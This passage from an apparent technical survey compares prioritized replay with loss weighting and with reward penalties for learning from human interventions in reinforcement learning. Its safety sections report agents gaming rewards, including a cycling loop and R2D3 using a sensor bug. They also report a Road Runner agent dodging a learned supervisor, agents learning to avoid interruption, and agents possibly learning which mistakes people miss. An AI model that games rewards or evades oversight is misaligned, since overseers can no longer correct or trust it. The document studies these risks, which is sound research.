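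Flags that depend only on the state and action would therefore be harmless if the agent stored its values in a table and learned only from TD errors. But DQfD also uses an imitation loss, which applies only to demonstrations and links the values of different actions in the same state. With this loss, more frequent replay can change which action the agent chooses, even when the values are stored in a table.

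Suppose the person jumped in a state where jumping is worth 1.0, and the agent has since found that moving left there is worth 1.6. For every demonstration in that state, the agent has ten transitions of its own. The table shows the values that minimise the squared TD error plus DQfD's imitation loss, with fixed targets and without the ten-step loss or importance-sampling weights.

| Training | Value of jumping | Value of moving left | Agent's choice |
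|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation loss, any sampling | 1.0 | 1.6 | Left |
| Imitation loss, uniform sampling | 1.5 | 1.55 | Left |
| Imitation loss, demonstrations 5 times as often | 1.5 | 1.35 | Jump |

With the extra replay, the agent goes back to copying the person although it has found something better.

In the earlier Montezuma's Revenge example, where all TD errors were zero, DQfD's bonus raised the human share from 1.8% to 22%. This has the same effect as sampling uniformly and multiplying the loss by 12.6 on demonstrations and by 0.79 on the agent's own transitions. The imitation loss therefore has an effective weight of 12.6 instead of its nominal 1, and imitation becomes 15.8 times as strong relative to learning from the agent's own data. Importance-sampling weights with $\beta = 0.6$ would reduce the factor of 15.8 to 3.0 if they also apply to the imitation loss.

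This complicates the missing DQfD experiment, which would remove the demonstrations' priority bonus. If scores fell, the cause could be less learning from the demonstrated rewards or just weaker imitation. A second run could also remove the bonus but multiply the imitation loss by the factor by which demonstration sampling dropped, which would keep imitation equally strong on average.

### When the priority depends on the error

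A flag's bonus changes how much a transition counts but keeps the form of its loss. A TD-error priority changes the form itself. Consider a loss $|\delta|^{\tau}/\tau$, where $\tau = 2$ gives the squared error and $\tau = 1$ the absolute error. Its gradient has size $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$. Prioritized sampling multiplies the average contribution by $|\delta|^{\alpha}$, and importance-sampling weights multiply it by $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$. Up to a common factor, the result is the gradient of a uniformly sampled loss with the power

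$$\tau + \alpha - \alpha\beta$$

Minimizing the squared error gives the mean of the targets, and minimizing the absolute error gives their median. Raising the error to a power above 2 gives outliers more influence than they have on the mean. In the blind-corner example, where one pass in ten ends in an accident worth −10, these losses would produce the following learned values:

| Loss | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Equivalent power | Learned value |
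|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | −2.0 |
| Squared error | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.36 | −1.7 |
| Squared error | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Absolute error | 0.6 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.25 |

Fujimoto and colleagues blame this outlier bias for the lower humanoid score when they added ordinary prioritized replay to TD3. In the fourth row, the absolute error and the priority combine into an ordinary squared error, so a prioritized scheme can be unbiased without importance-sampling weights.

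They also consider powers between 1 and 2 acceptable, since an estimate nearer the median is less sensitive to errors in the targets. That is reasonable for noisy value estimates, but a designer who wants the agent to learn from rare accidents should be careful, because in the last row the agent learns only a quarter of the accident's effect on the average.

In DQfD, the bonus partly removes this distortion for demonstrations. As the TD error grows from 0 to 1, the sampling factor for a demonstration rises only from 1 to 1.32, so its effective loss stays close to the squared error. For the agent's own transitions, the factor rises from 0.06 to 1, so before any correction the effective loss grows roughly as the error to the power 2.4.

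### Testing the two forms against each other

Fujimoto and colleagues built a matched pair of methods to compare the two approaches. Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP) changes the sampling. It uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that, and gives each transition the priority

$$\max(|\delta|^{\alpha}, 1)$$

It therefore samples all small errors equally and needs no importance-sampling weights. Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL) samples uniformly and has the same expected gradient as LAP. Its loss is

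$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\begin{cases}0.5\,\delta^2 & \text{if } |\delta| \le 1\\[2pt] \dfrac{|\delta|^{1+\alpha}}{1+\alpha} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the mean LAP priority. With $\alpha = 0.4$, LAP draws a transition with an error of 5 about 1.9 times as often as one with a small error, and the gradient has size 1 each time. PAL draws both equally often and gives the first a gradient of size 1.9, before dividing by $\lambda$. Neither exaggerates accidents, but both understate them. In the blind-corner example, they would learn a value of about −0.28.

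Each method was added to TD3 and tested on five simulated movement tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs per task. The table gives average final scores.

| Task | TD3, uniform replay | Ordinary prioritized replay | LAP | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,437 | 5,629 | 7,856 | 8,266 |
| Ant | 6,470 | 6,279 | 6,913 | 6,476 |
| HalfCheetah | 13,571 | 13,928 | 14,837 | 15,012 |
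| Walker2d | 4,692 | 4,719 | 5,231 | 5,219 |
| Hopper | 3,393 | 3,276 | 3,247 | 3,129 |

LAP and PAL performed about equally well, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals on every task. On Humanoid, both clearly beat uniform replay and ordinary prioritization. PAL doesn't use prioritized sampling, so the improvement on these tasks evidently came from the loss. The Huber loss alone doesn't explain the improvement, because TD3 with just that loss scored only 5,039 on Humanoid.

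The two forms differed much more on ten Atari games. The baseline was Double DQN, a deep Q-learning agent that uses double Q-learning.

| Method | Mean gain over Double DQN | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prioritized replay | 38% | 15% |
| LAP | 148% | 24% |
| PAL | 20% | 7% |

A few games account for much of LAP's mean gain, but LAP also does better on the median. PAL did worse than ordinary prioritized replay on six of the ten games. Since LAP and PAL have the same expected gradient for a given network and buffer, the difference in their results must come from something the theorem leaves out. Fujimoto and colleagues point to the longer horizons and sparse rewards in some of the games. Batch size may also have contributed. The Atari agents trained on batches of 32 and the MuJoCo agents on 256, and gradients from smaller batches vary more around the average.

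Saglam and colleagues later tested LAP, with mixed results. With TD3, LAP's average score after a million steps was higher than uniform replay's on seven of eight tasks, and clearly higher on HalfCheetah (10,053 against 7,825). On Humanoid, the difference (4,998 against 4,802) was well within the uncertainty. With SAC, another actor-critic algorithm, LAP's average was lower than uniform replay's on Ant and Hopper, though the intervals overlapped. LAP is therefore not a reliable improvement for continuous control. Neither set of experiments used human flags.

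Changing the loss takes a few lines of code, whereas a prioritized buffer has to maintain and search a tree of priorities. In timing tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, their own prioritized buffer added 11 minutes per million steps, and a widely used implementation from OpenAI added over three hours.

### What the average gradient leaves out

Extra sampling and loss weighting differ most directly in *variance*, the amount by which individual updates scatter around their average. In the buffer with 50 flagged transitions, about a fifth of uniformly drawn batches of 32 contain no flagged transition. In the rest, loss weighting counts each flagged transition 4.17 times. If flagged and unflagged gradients are typically the same size, the mean squared gradient of a single sample is 53% higher with loss weighting than with extra sampling.

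The comparison reverses when the flagged transitions' mean squared gradient is less than a fifth of the others'. This could easily happen with demonstrations the agent has already learned.

The difference is much larger when the human share is fixed at half. With 2,000 human transitions in a buffer of a million, uniform sampling would need a loss weight of 250 on each human transition and about 0.5 on each of the others to match that share. If all gradients were the same size, the mean squared gradient per sample would be about 125 times as large as it would be if the human data were sampled more often, so in practice a designer would have to change the sampling.

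Lower variance doesn't guarantee better learning. A version of LAP that used the absolute error, whose equal-sized steps should keep variance low, scored 6,185 on Humanoid, against 7,856 with the Huber loss. The two versions also have different average gradients for small errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variance, but steps that never shrink near the target can easily overshoot it.

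This scatter affects adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which was used in the MuJoCo experiments and divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size. In the flagged-buffer example, if noise dominates, the 53% larger mean square with loss weights would make Adam's steps about 19% smaller than with extra sampling. The two methods would therefore change the network by different amounts on average, even though their average gradients are identical.

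The number of updates also matters. Suppose the critic stores its values in a table and moves an estimate 30% of the way towards its target on each update. One update with a weight of 4.17 moves it 125% of the way, which overshoots, while four ordinary updates move it 76% of the way. At a rate of 1%, the weighted update moves it about 4.2% of the way and the four ordinary updates about 3.9%, so the choice hardly matters.

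In an actor-critic agent, the sampled batch usually trains the actor as well as the critic. Extra sampling raises the flagged share of the actor's training states from 5% to 20.8%, but a weight on the critic's loss leaves it at 5%. Matching the effect of extra sampling would require weighting every loss computed from the batch. A designer may instead prefer to emphasize flagged transitions only for the critic, because Saglam and colleagues found evidence that transitions with large errors can mislead the actor.

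Their own method uses PAL for the critic's uniform samples and LAP for its prioritized ones. On HalfCheetah it scored 11,225, compared with 4,580 without LAP and 7,561 without PAL.

The theorem also holds only for a snapshot of the buffer. As *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) notes, priorities, and therefore the sampling distribution, change each time the agent samples a transition. LAP can also use outdated priorities, whereas PAL calculates each weight from the current error. Even a small difference between the networks trained with LAP and PAL can lead to different actions and therefore different data.

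Recent theory hasn't closed this gap. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which studies learning from the pooled experience of 96 robots, proves that its non-uniform replay improves expected reward more than uniform replay does. But the proof covers only a single update using the average gradient, under simplifying assumptions, and the evidence that the advantage holds over repeated training is experimental.

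*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) says it is still unclear when non-uniform replay consistently helps. It distinguishes how recent the sampled transitions are, how many the agent replays per environment step, and how evenly the sampling covers the buffer. By entropy, the usual measure of this spread, sampling from the buffer with 50 flagged transitions is equivalent to sampling uniformly from 858 transitions. Weighting the loss instead would keep the sampling uniform over all 1,000.

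### A replay priority inside the reward

The equivalence concerns a weight that multiplies the loss. *Video-FLAIR* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2026) links priority to the objective differently, by adding a stored replay priority to the reward. The system trains a model to answer questions about images and videos and to decide how much reasoning each question needs. The model writes eight answers per question, and a second model scores how well the visual evidence supports the reasoning. The priority comes from these scores, with no human flags.

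For each question, the priority is the absolute verifier score plus 1 minus the reward for a correct answer. The buffer keeps the highest priority recorded for the question. If $p$ is that priority, the verifier's part of the reward increases by

$$0.15 \cdot \min(p/2,\ 1)$$

A wrong answer with a verifier score of 0.6 has a priority of 1.6, which adds 0.12 to the reward the next time the question appears. This bonus is meant to keep the model learning from questions that have been difficult for it.

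The bonus probably does not do this. Training compares each part of an answer's reward with the average for the eight answers to the same question. If all eight receive the extra 0.12, the average also rises by 0.12 and the bonus cancels out. Some effect could remain if the reward reaches its upper limit or the stored priority changes while the system is scoring the group. Kulkarni and Fazli expect a larger bonus to over-represent hard examples, but they report no test that isolates its effect. Multiplying the whole group's update by a priority would give the question more weight without this cancellation.

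In Q-learning, which has no such group comparison, a reward bonus would have a different effect because it would raise the action's target. In the first example, the target for pushing down, which jammed the plug, was 0.18. If a person flagged this mistake and the system added 0.12 to its reward, the target would rise to 0.30, making the mistake look better. Replaying the transition more often, or multiplying its loss, would leave the target at 0.18.

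## Is changing the data safer than changing the objective?

Replaying human corrections more often leaves the task reward as the designer wrote it. The alternative is to change the objective, for instance by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a person has to step in. Replay sounds more cautious, but "safer" can mean several things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another:

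- Does the behaviour that was best under the original reward stay the best?
- Can the agent earn more from the change itself, without doing the task any better?
- Does the agent learn to avoid human oversight, or to provoke it?
- How much harm does a mistaken person do?
- Can the designer undo the change?

### Ways to put a correction into the objective

The most direct way is a penalty. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch Atari agents and block any action that would cause a "catastrophe", meaning an outcome the supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training. When the person blocks an action, the game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward:

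$$r_t = \begin{cases} r^* & \text{if the person blocks } a_t \\ R(s_t,a_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

After about four and a half hours, a classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, takes over supervision. Saunders and colleagues call the whole scheme HIRL.

Wu and colleagues also penalize takeovers in PHIL-TD3, the driving agent that gives human steps a priority bonus based on their estimated quality. They add $r_{\text{pen}} = -10$, the same penalty as for a collision, to the reward on the first step of each takeover. They don't penalize later steps because the person is driving by then.

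*RLIF* (2023) goes further and makes interventions the only reward signal. In its simplest form, the reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if a person takes over at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The method needs no task reward. The agent learned from this signal with RLPD, the algorithm behind HIL-SERL, without modification.

An imitation loss leaves the reward alone but gives the actor something else to optimise. With $a^H$ as the person's action and $\omega$ as a weight, a common form is

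$$-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \omega\,\lVert \pi(s) - a^H\rVert^2$$

*Potential-based shaping* changes the reward in a restricted way. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that rates how promising each state is. Each step then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A person's judgment can go into $\Phi$, for instance as a low potential for states the person has marked as dangerous.

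The same flag can have very different effects depending on which of these changes is used. For example, a robot might carry cups across a room and earn reward only for deliveries. Carrying a cup fast is worth 0.72 and carrying it slowly 0.65, because a later delivery counts for less. A supervisor flags every fast carry because there are people in the room. The table covers an agent that stores its values in a lookup table.

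| Change | Value of carrying fast | Value of carrying slowly | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.65 | Fast |
| Replay flagged steps 100 times as often | 0.72 | 0.65 | Fast |
| Potential-based shaping, with $\Phi = 0.3$ in the current state | 0.42 | 0.35 | Fast |
| Penalty of 0.2 for each flagged step | 0.52 | 0.65 | Slow |

Extra replay only makes the estimate of 0.72 more accurate, so it doesn't discourage what the supervisor flagged. An imitation loss could teach the robot to move more slowly if the supervisor had taken over and carried a cup slowly, but a flag contains no action to copy.

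### Does the best behaviour stay the best?

Potential-based shaping can't change which action is best, because the added rewards cancel over time. From a starting state $s_0$, they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. (If the episode ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.) The total depends only on the starting state, so all the action values in a state shift by the same amount; in the cup example, both fall by 0.3. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other change may make a worse policy look best unless the designer can assume more about the task.

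Wu and colleagues argue that their takeover penalty is potential-based. They give unacceptable states a potential of $r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma$ and all others zero, so a step from an acceptable state into an unacceptable one earns exactly $r_{\text{pen}}$. They concede that the proof requires a person to judge the same state the same way every time, which is hard in practice.

The proof has another gap. When the car leaves an unacceptable state, the shaping formula requires a reward of $-r_{\text{pen}}/\gamma$, or about +10.5 with the paper's settings. The algorithm never gives this reward, so the penalties don't cancel, and behaviour that triggers takeovers loses value relative to other behaviour.

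Penalizing takeovers doesn't necessarily change which policy is optimal. If people step in only when the agent does something the best policy would not do, the best policy is never penalized, and the penalty can only lower the value of other policies. RLIF depends even more on the supervisor, because nothing else in its objective describes the task. If the supervisor only prevented collisions, a parked car would get a perfect score. Real supervisors probably give more information than that, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when progress stalls.

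An imitation loss can move the optimum whenever the person's action isn't the best one. Replay preserves the optimum when values are stored in a table, provided the agent learns only from TD errors and the flags don't depend on outcomes. With a neural network, oversampling is equivalent on average to reweighting the loss, so it can change which action has the highest estimated value. Replay therefore has no general guarantee like the one for shaping. Its main advantage over a penalty is that the agent still computes every target from the original reward.

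That advantage matters only if the original reward is right. If the reward favours the wrong behaviour, a method that provably cannot change which behaviour is optimal cannot correct the error. The cup robot shows why a designer might want to change the optimum on purpose.

### Exploiting the change, or exploiting the reward

Added rewards have long caused unintended behavior. In the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based. If the progress reward had been potential-based, the cyclist would have lost whatever it gained by approaching the goal when it rode away again.

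*Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* warns that reward shaping often leads agents to exploit the modified reward. A replay priority doesn't create this problem, because the agent gets no reward when the system samples a transition more often. But the paper's own agent, R2D3, exploited the original task.

In the Wall Sensor Stack task, the agent is supposed to stack two blocks so that one stays in contact with a wall sensor and holds a door open. The human demonstrators did this, but R2D3 found a bug in the environment. If it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active after contact ended. The reward was for reaching the apple behind the door, so the agent received the same reward whether it stacked the blocks or used the bug.

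The human recordings helped R2D3 find reward but didn't make it stick to the human strategy. A larger share of human recordings might have kept it closer to what people did, but larger shares generally lowered its success rate.

The Atari game Road Runner has a similar flaw in its scoring. Agents often discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. Saunders and colleagues say a human player would never get stuck in this strategy. They defined any death on the first level as a catastrophe and used the Blocker to prevent these deaths.

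Their first version worked for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The penalty didn't help, because the agent received it only when the Blocker blocked an action.

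Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. This lowered the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. In Pong, where the catastrophe was much simpler, the Blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe, even by an agent previously rewarded for causing them.

So an agent can exploit a learned supervisor, even if the designer only meant the supervisor to protect it. *UniIntervene++* trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy and lets it decide when to step in and what correction to make. A human can still take over as a backstop, which seems wise given what happened in Road Runner.

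### Remembering dangers that people prevent

The best safety argument for replay is that agents forget catastrophic states. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) found that deep reinforcement learning agents tend to return to these states periodically, even in toy problems, because they forget them as their policies change.

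Saunders and colleagues saw the same pattern in Pong, where they defined moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. In one comparison, a person first blocked every catastrophe. After the blocking ended, the agent received a penalty for each catastrophe that was larger than anything it could gain in an episode. Catastrophes became rare but did not stop.

To find out why, they counted how often an agent still under the Blocker's supervision attempted a catastrophe. The table gives attempts per episode.

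| How the agent chooses actions | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The agent's attempts at the catastrophic action became much rarer only when learning stopped. Always taking the most probable action did not have this effect, which suggests that random choices were not the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

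The Pong agent used A3C, an algorithm that learns from recent experience and has no replay buffer, so it had no stored catastrophes to replay. Collecting new ones would have been slow. A person needed about four hours to label 120 attempted catastrophes when the agent was making one every 166 observations. After the agent learned to avoid them, the rate fell to about one in 100,000, and collecting another 120 would have taken 110 days.

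Keeping the flagged transitions permanently would avoid that problem. In a buffer of a million transitions, uniform replay with batches of 32 would draw one of the 120 flagged transitions about once in 260 batches. Sampling them 20 times as often would raise that to about once in 13 batches.

A replay buffer may not be enough, though. The Space Invaders agent trained with only a penalty kept causing catastrophes, even though its buffer held a million transitions. But that agent trained for 2.5 million steps, so its earliest experience left the buffer, and the algorithm limited every penalty to −1. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what permanent retention and a larger penalty would do.

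Replay also can't preserve a lesson that isn't in the buffer. If a person blocks the paddle before it enters the forbidden zone, the game continues normally, and without a penalty the stored step contains nothing bad. Replaying that step more often could even teach the agent that the edge of the zone is harmless. For dangers that people always prevent, the designer needs to add a penalty or a record of a real or simulated accident. Replay can then help stop the agent from forgetting it. PHIL-TD3 combines a takeover penalty with extra replay, but its published results don't measure forgetting.

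Lipton and colleagues changed the objective instead. Their agent has a separate "fear" model that predicts the probability of an imminent catastrophe, and this prediction serves as a penalty in Q-learning. They prove a limit on how much the penalty can reduce average return and show that the method tolerates errors in the fear model. Since the fear model is a classifier, an agent might still find dangers the model misses, as happened with the Blocker.

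### Does the agent learn to avoid or provoke oversight?

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If the agent treats the shutdowns as part of the task, each trip outside is worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting, so it learns to stay indoors even though the designer wanted it to go out.

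They therefore treat an interruption as a temporary change in who chooses the action. With $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ as the policy imposed during an interruption, the combined policy is

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \left(1-\theta_t I(s)\right)\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that a requested interruption takes effect. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as well as possible assuming that nobody will interrupt it again.

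Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Its target uses the agent's best next action, even if a person makes the agent take a different one, so interruptions affect which steps it experiences but not the value it learns for each one. Sarsa, an on-policy algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so the values it learns reflect the interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which the best policy earns 1 per step but leads to a state where interruptions are common. Sarsa can instead learn a policy that earns a steady 0.9 elsewhere. They correct this by computing Sarsa's target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy. The target for HIL-SERL's critic similarly uses a movement proposed by the actor. The ten-step targets that Hester and colleagues use in DQfD include the person's later actions, so the proof for Q-learning doesn't cover them.

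The proof requires a task with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. If an interruption always took effect in some state, the agent could never try the actions it prevents. The proof therefore lets $\theta_t$ approach 1 only gradually, for instance as $1 - 1/\log t$. On that schedule, the system would still ignore about 7% of requested interruptions after a million steps, which would be unacceptable for a robot that could injure someone.

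Orseau and Armstrong's result also assumes a correct reward, and it leaves open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safely interruptible. They warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories or altering the training examples is likely to introduce a bias. Their theorem therefore supports off-policy learning from takeovers, but it doesn't show that replaying those takeovers more often is harmless.

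A takeover penalty lacks this neutrality because it is meant to teach the agent to avoid takeovers. The agent can avoid them by acting better, or by acting badly in ways the supervisor doesn't notice. Under RLIF, avoiding takeovers is the whole objective. An agent that can't observe the supervisor can't behave differently when nobody is watching, but it can still learn which kinds of mistakes people tend to miss.

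The opposite problem is also possible. Suppose a robot can free a jammed plug by itself 20% of the time, and a person can always free it. With a reward of 1 for success and no discounting, one-step targets eventually give the jam a value of 0.2, but a longer return that includes the person's rescue gives it a value of 1. The robot would then have little reason to avoid jams. Teegavarapu and colleagues add an extra reward for intervention steps, which in principle carries a similar risk.

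There is little experimental evidence on either problem. The robot and driving studies test their agents without help after training, which would expose an agent that can't manage alone. But they don't compare how often agents make mistakes that supervisors catch with how often agents make mistakes that supervisors miss.

### When the person is wrong

A mistaken takeover does more direct damage through a penalty than through replay. Suppose a tight but safe merge has a value of 9, and waiting for a larger gap has a value of 7. If a nervous supervisor interrupts 30% of the tight merges, and each interruption adds a penalty of −10 to the merge, the merge's estimated value falls to 6 and the car learns to wait. Without the penalty, one-step Q-learning from the same takeovers would leave the merge at 9, because the stored data would record braking, not merging, as the action when the supervisor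 brakes.

A poor corrective action does less harm with prioritized replay or RLIF than with an imitation loss. If the person brakes too hard and is hit from behind, the task reward will be low, and extra replay will teach the agent this sooner. RLIF can work with a poor correction as long as the decision to step in was good. An imitation loss pulls the agent towards the person's action whatever happened next.

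Wu and colleagues used random corrections, which gave only weak support for this. They kept the same rules for when to intervene, so they didn't test mistaken takeovers.

Mo and colleagues trained SiLRI, which has an imitation loss, with crude corrections that only moved the arm to safety. Its success rate stayed low for a long time, rose sharply, and later fell again.

The timing of real takeovers is unreliable too. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' box-pushing experiment, where people chose when to step in, RLIF finished ahead of HIL-SERL, which relies mainly on replay. This is evidence that replay is not always more robust to human error, though it comes from one simulated task.

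### Undoing the change

The designer can remove a flag from the buffer, and the next batch will reflect the new priority. The effect on the network is harder to undo, because the network has already trained on the old mixture and may not recover from early overfitting even with plenty of new data. Restoring a copy of the network saved before the change is therefore more reliable than resetting the priorities.

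A penalty has the same effect on the network and can also destroy information in the buffer. HIRL replaces the task reward with the penalty, so the task reward is lost unless the designer stores it elsewhere. PHIL-TD3 adds its penalty before storing the transition, but it also records who was in control. The designer could use that record to find the first step of each takeover and subtract the penalty. Storing the task reward and the penalty separately would make this unnecessary.

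Potential-based shaping is the easiest to reverse exactly, at least for a table of values. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. The designer can therefore stop the extra reward, add $\Phi(s)$ to every value in the table, and get the unshaped agent back. Setting the weight of an imitation loss to zero turns the loss off, but doesn't remove what the actor has already learned from it.

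None of the studies discussed here removes a human-derived priority or penalty and measures how long its influence on behaviour lasts.

### Which change works better on the same task?

The PHIL-TD3 experiments come close to comparing the methods directly. All the agents in the table use TD3 and ordinary prioritized replay. The table gives distances in metres, as averages and standard deviations over 50 test drives. The full distances are about 21 and 80 metres.

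| Agent | Takeover penalty | Imitation loss | Priority bonus for human steps | Left turn | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-TD3 | Yes | No | No | 20.87 ± 1.76 | 76.27 ± 16.00 |
| IA-TD3 | Yes | Yes | No | 20.37 ± 2.58 | 79.26 ± 5.90 |
| PHIL-TD3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.28 ± 0.02 | 80.15 ± 0.08 |

Adding the imitation loss helped in congestion but not on the left turn, while adding the priority bonus made the agent more reliable on both tasks. In a harder version where the agent saw only one image at a time, performance dropped less for the two agents with an imitation loss than for HI-TD3. All three agents have the penalty, so the table can't show what it contributes.

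Wu and colleagues also ablated the penalty, the imitation loss and the replay scheme. They report that all three help and that the replay scheme is crucial to final performance, but they show these results only as learning curves for reward and distance. The ablation therefore supports adding extra replay to changes in the objective, but does not show whether replay could replace them.

More recent robot experiments support changing the objective. Res-HIL, by Iavorskaia and colleagues, draws half of each batch from human data. It learned more slowly without its takeover penalty and mostly failed without its imitation loss.

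Mo and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of using interventions on a real robot arm. The table gives each method's success rate, in percent, without human help.

| Method | How it uses interventions | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Mainly as replay data for the critic | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| HG-DAgger | Imitation only, without the task reward | 64 | 26 | 12 |
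| HACO | To learn values, without the task reward | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| PVP* | To adjust the critic, with the task reward | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| SiLRI | Replay and an imitation loss | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| OHP-RL | Replay and a loss that favours the person's action over the rejected one | 100 | 70 | 68 |

Both methods that ignored the task reward did poorly. HACO differs from RLIF, but its result suggests that relying on interventions alone is risky when success is rare. HIL-SERL did well on the bell task and much worse on the harder tasks, where an additional loss on the actor helped most. In a separate test on the bell task, an actor trained with OHP-RL's preference loss but without ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded only 34% of the time, so the task reward and the human signal both mattered.

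The success rate in the bell task also doesn't show whether the arm approached safely. The arm should approach from above, because a sideways collision can tip the bell over. Mo and colleagues found that a policy trained without the preference signal tended to seek quick contact and often moved sideways close to the bell. The reward depended only on completing the task, so a successful press earned the same reward from any direction.

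None of these comparisons tests extra replay alone against a takeover penalty alone, and most measure success or distance rather than harm. A better test would train several copies of one agent on the same recorded takeovers. One copy would replay them more often, a second would add a takeover penalty, a third would add an imitation loss, and a fourth would combine the penalty with extra replay. The experimenters would then stop supervising, count dangerous actions over a long period of further training, and repeat the test with some takeovers deliberately mistimed.
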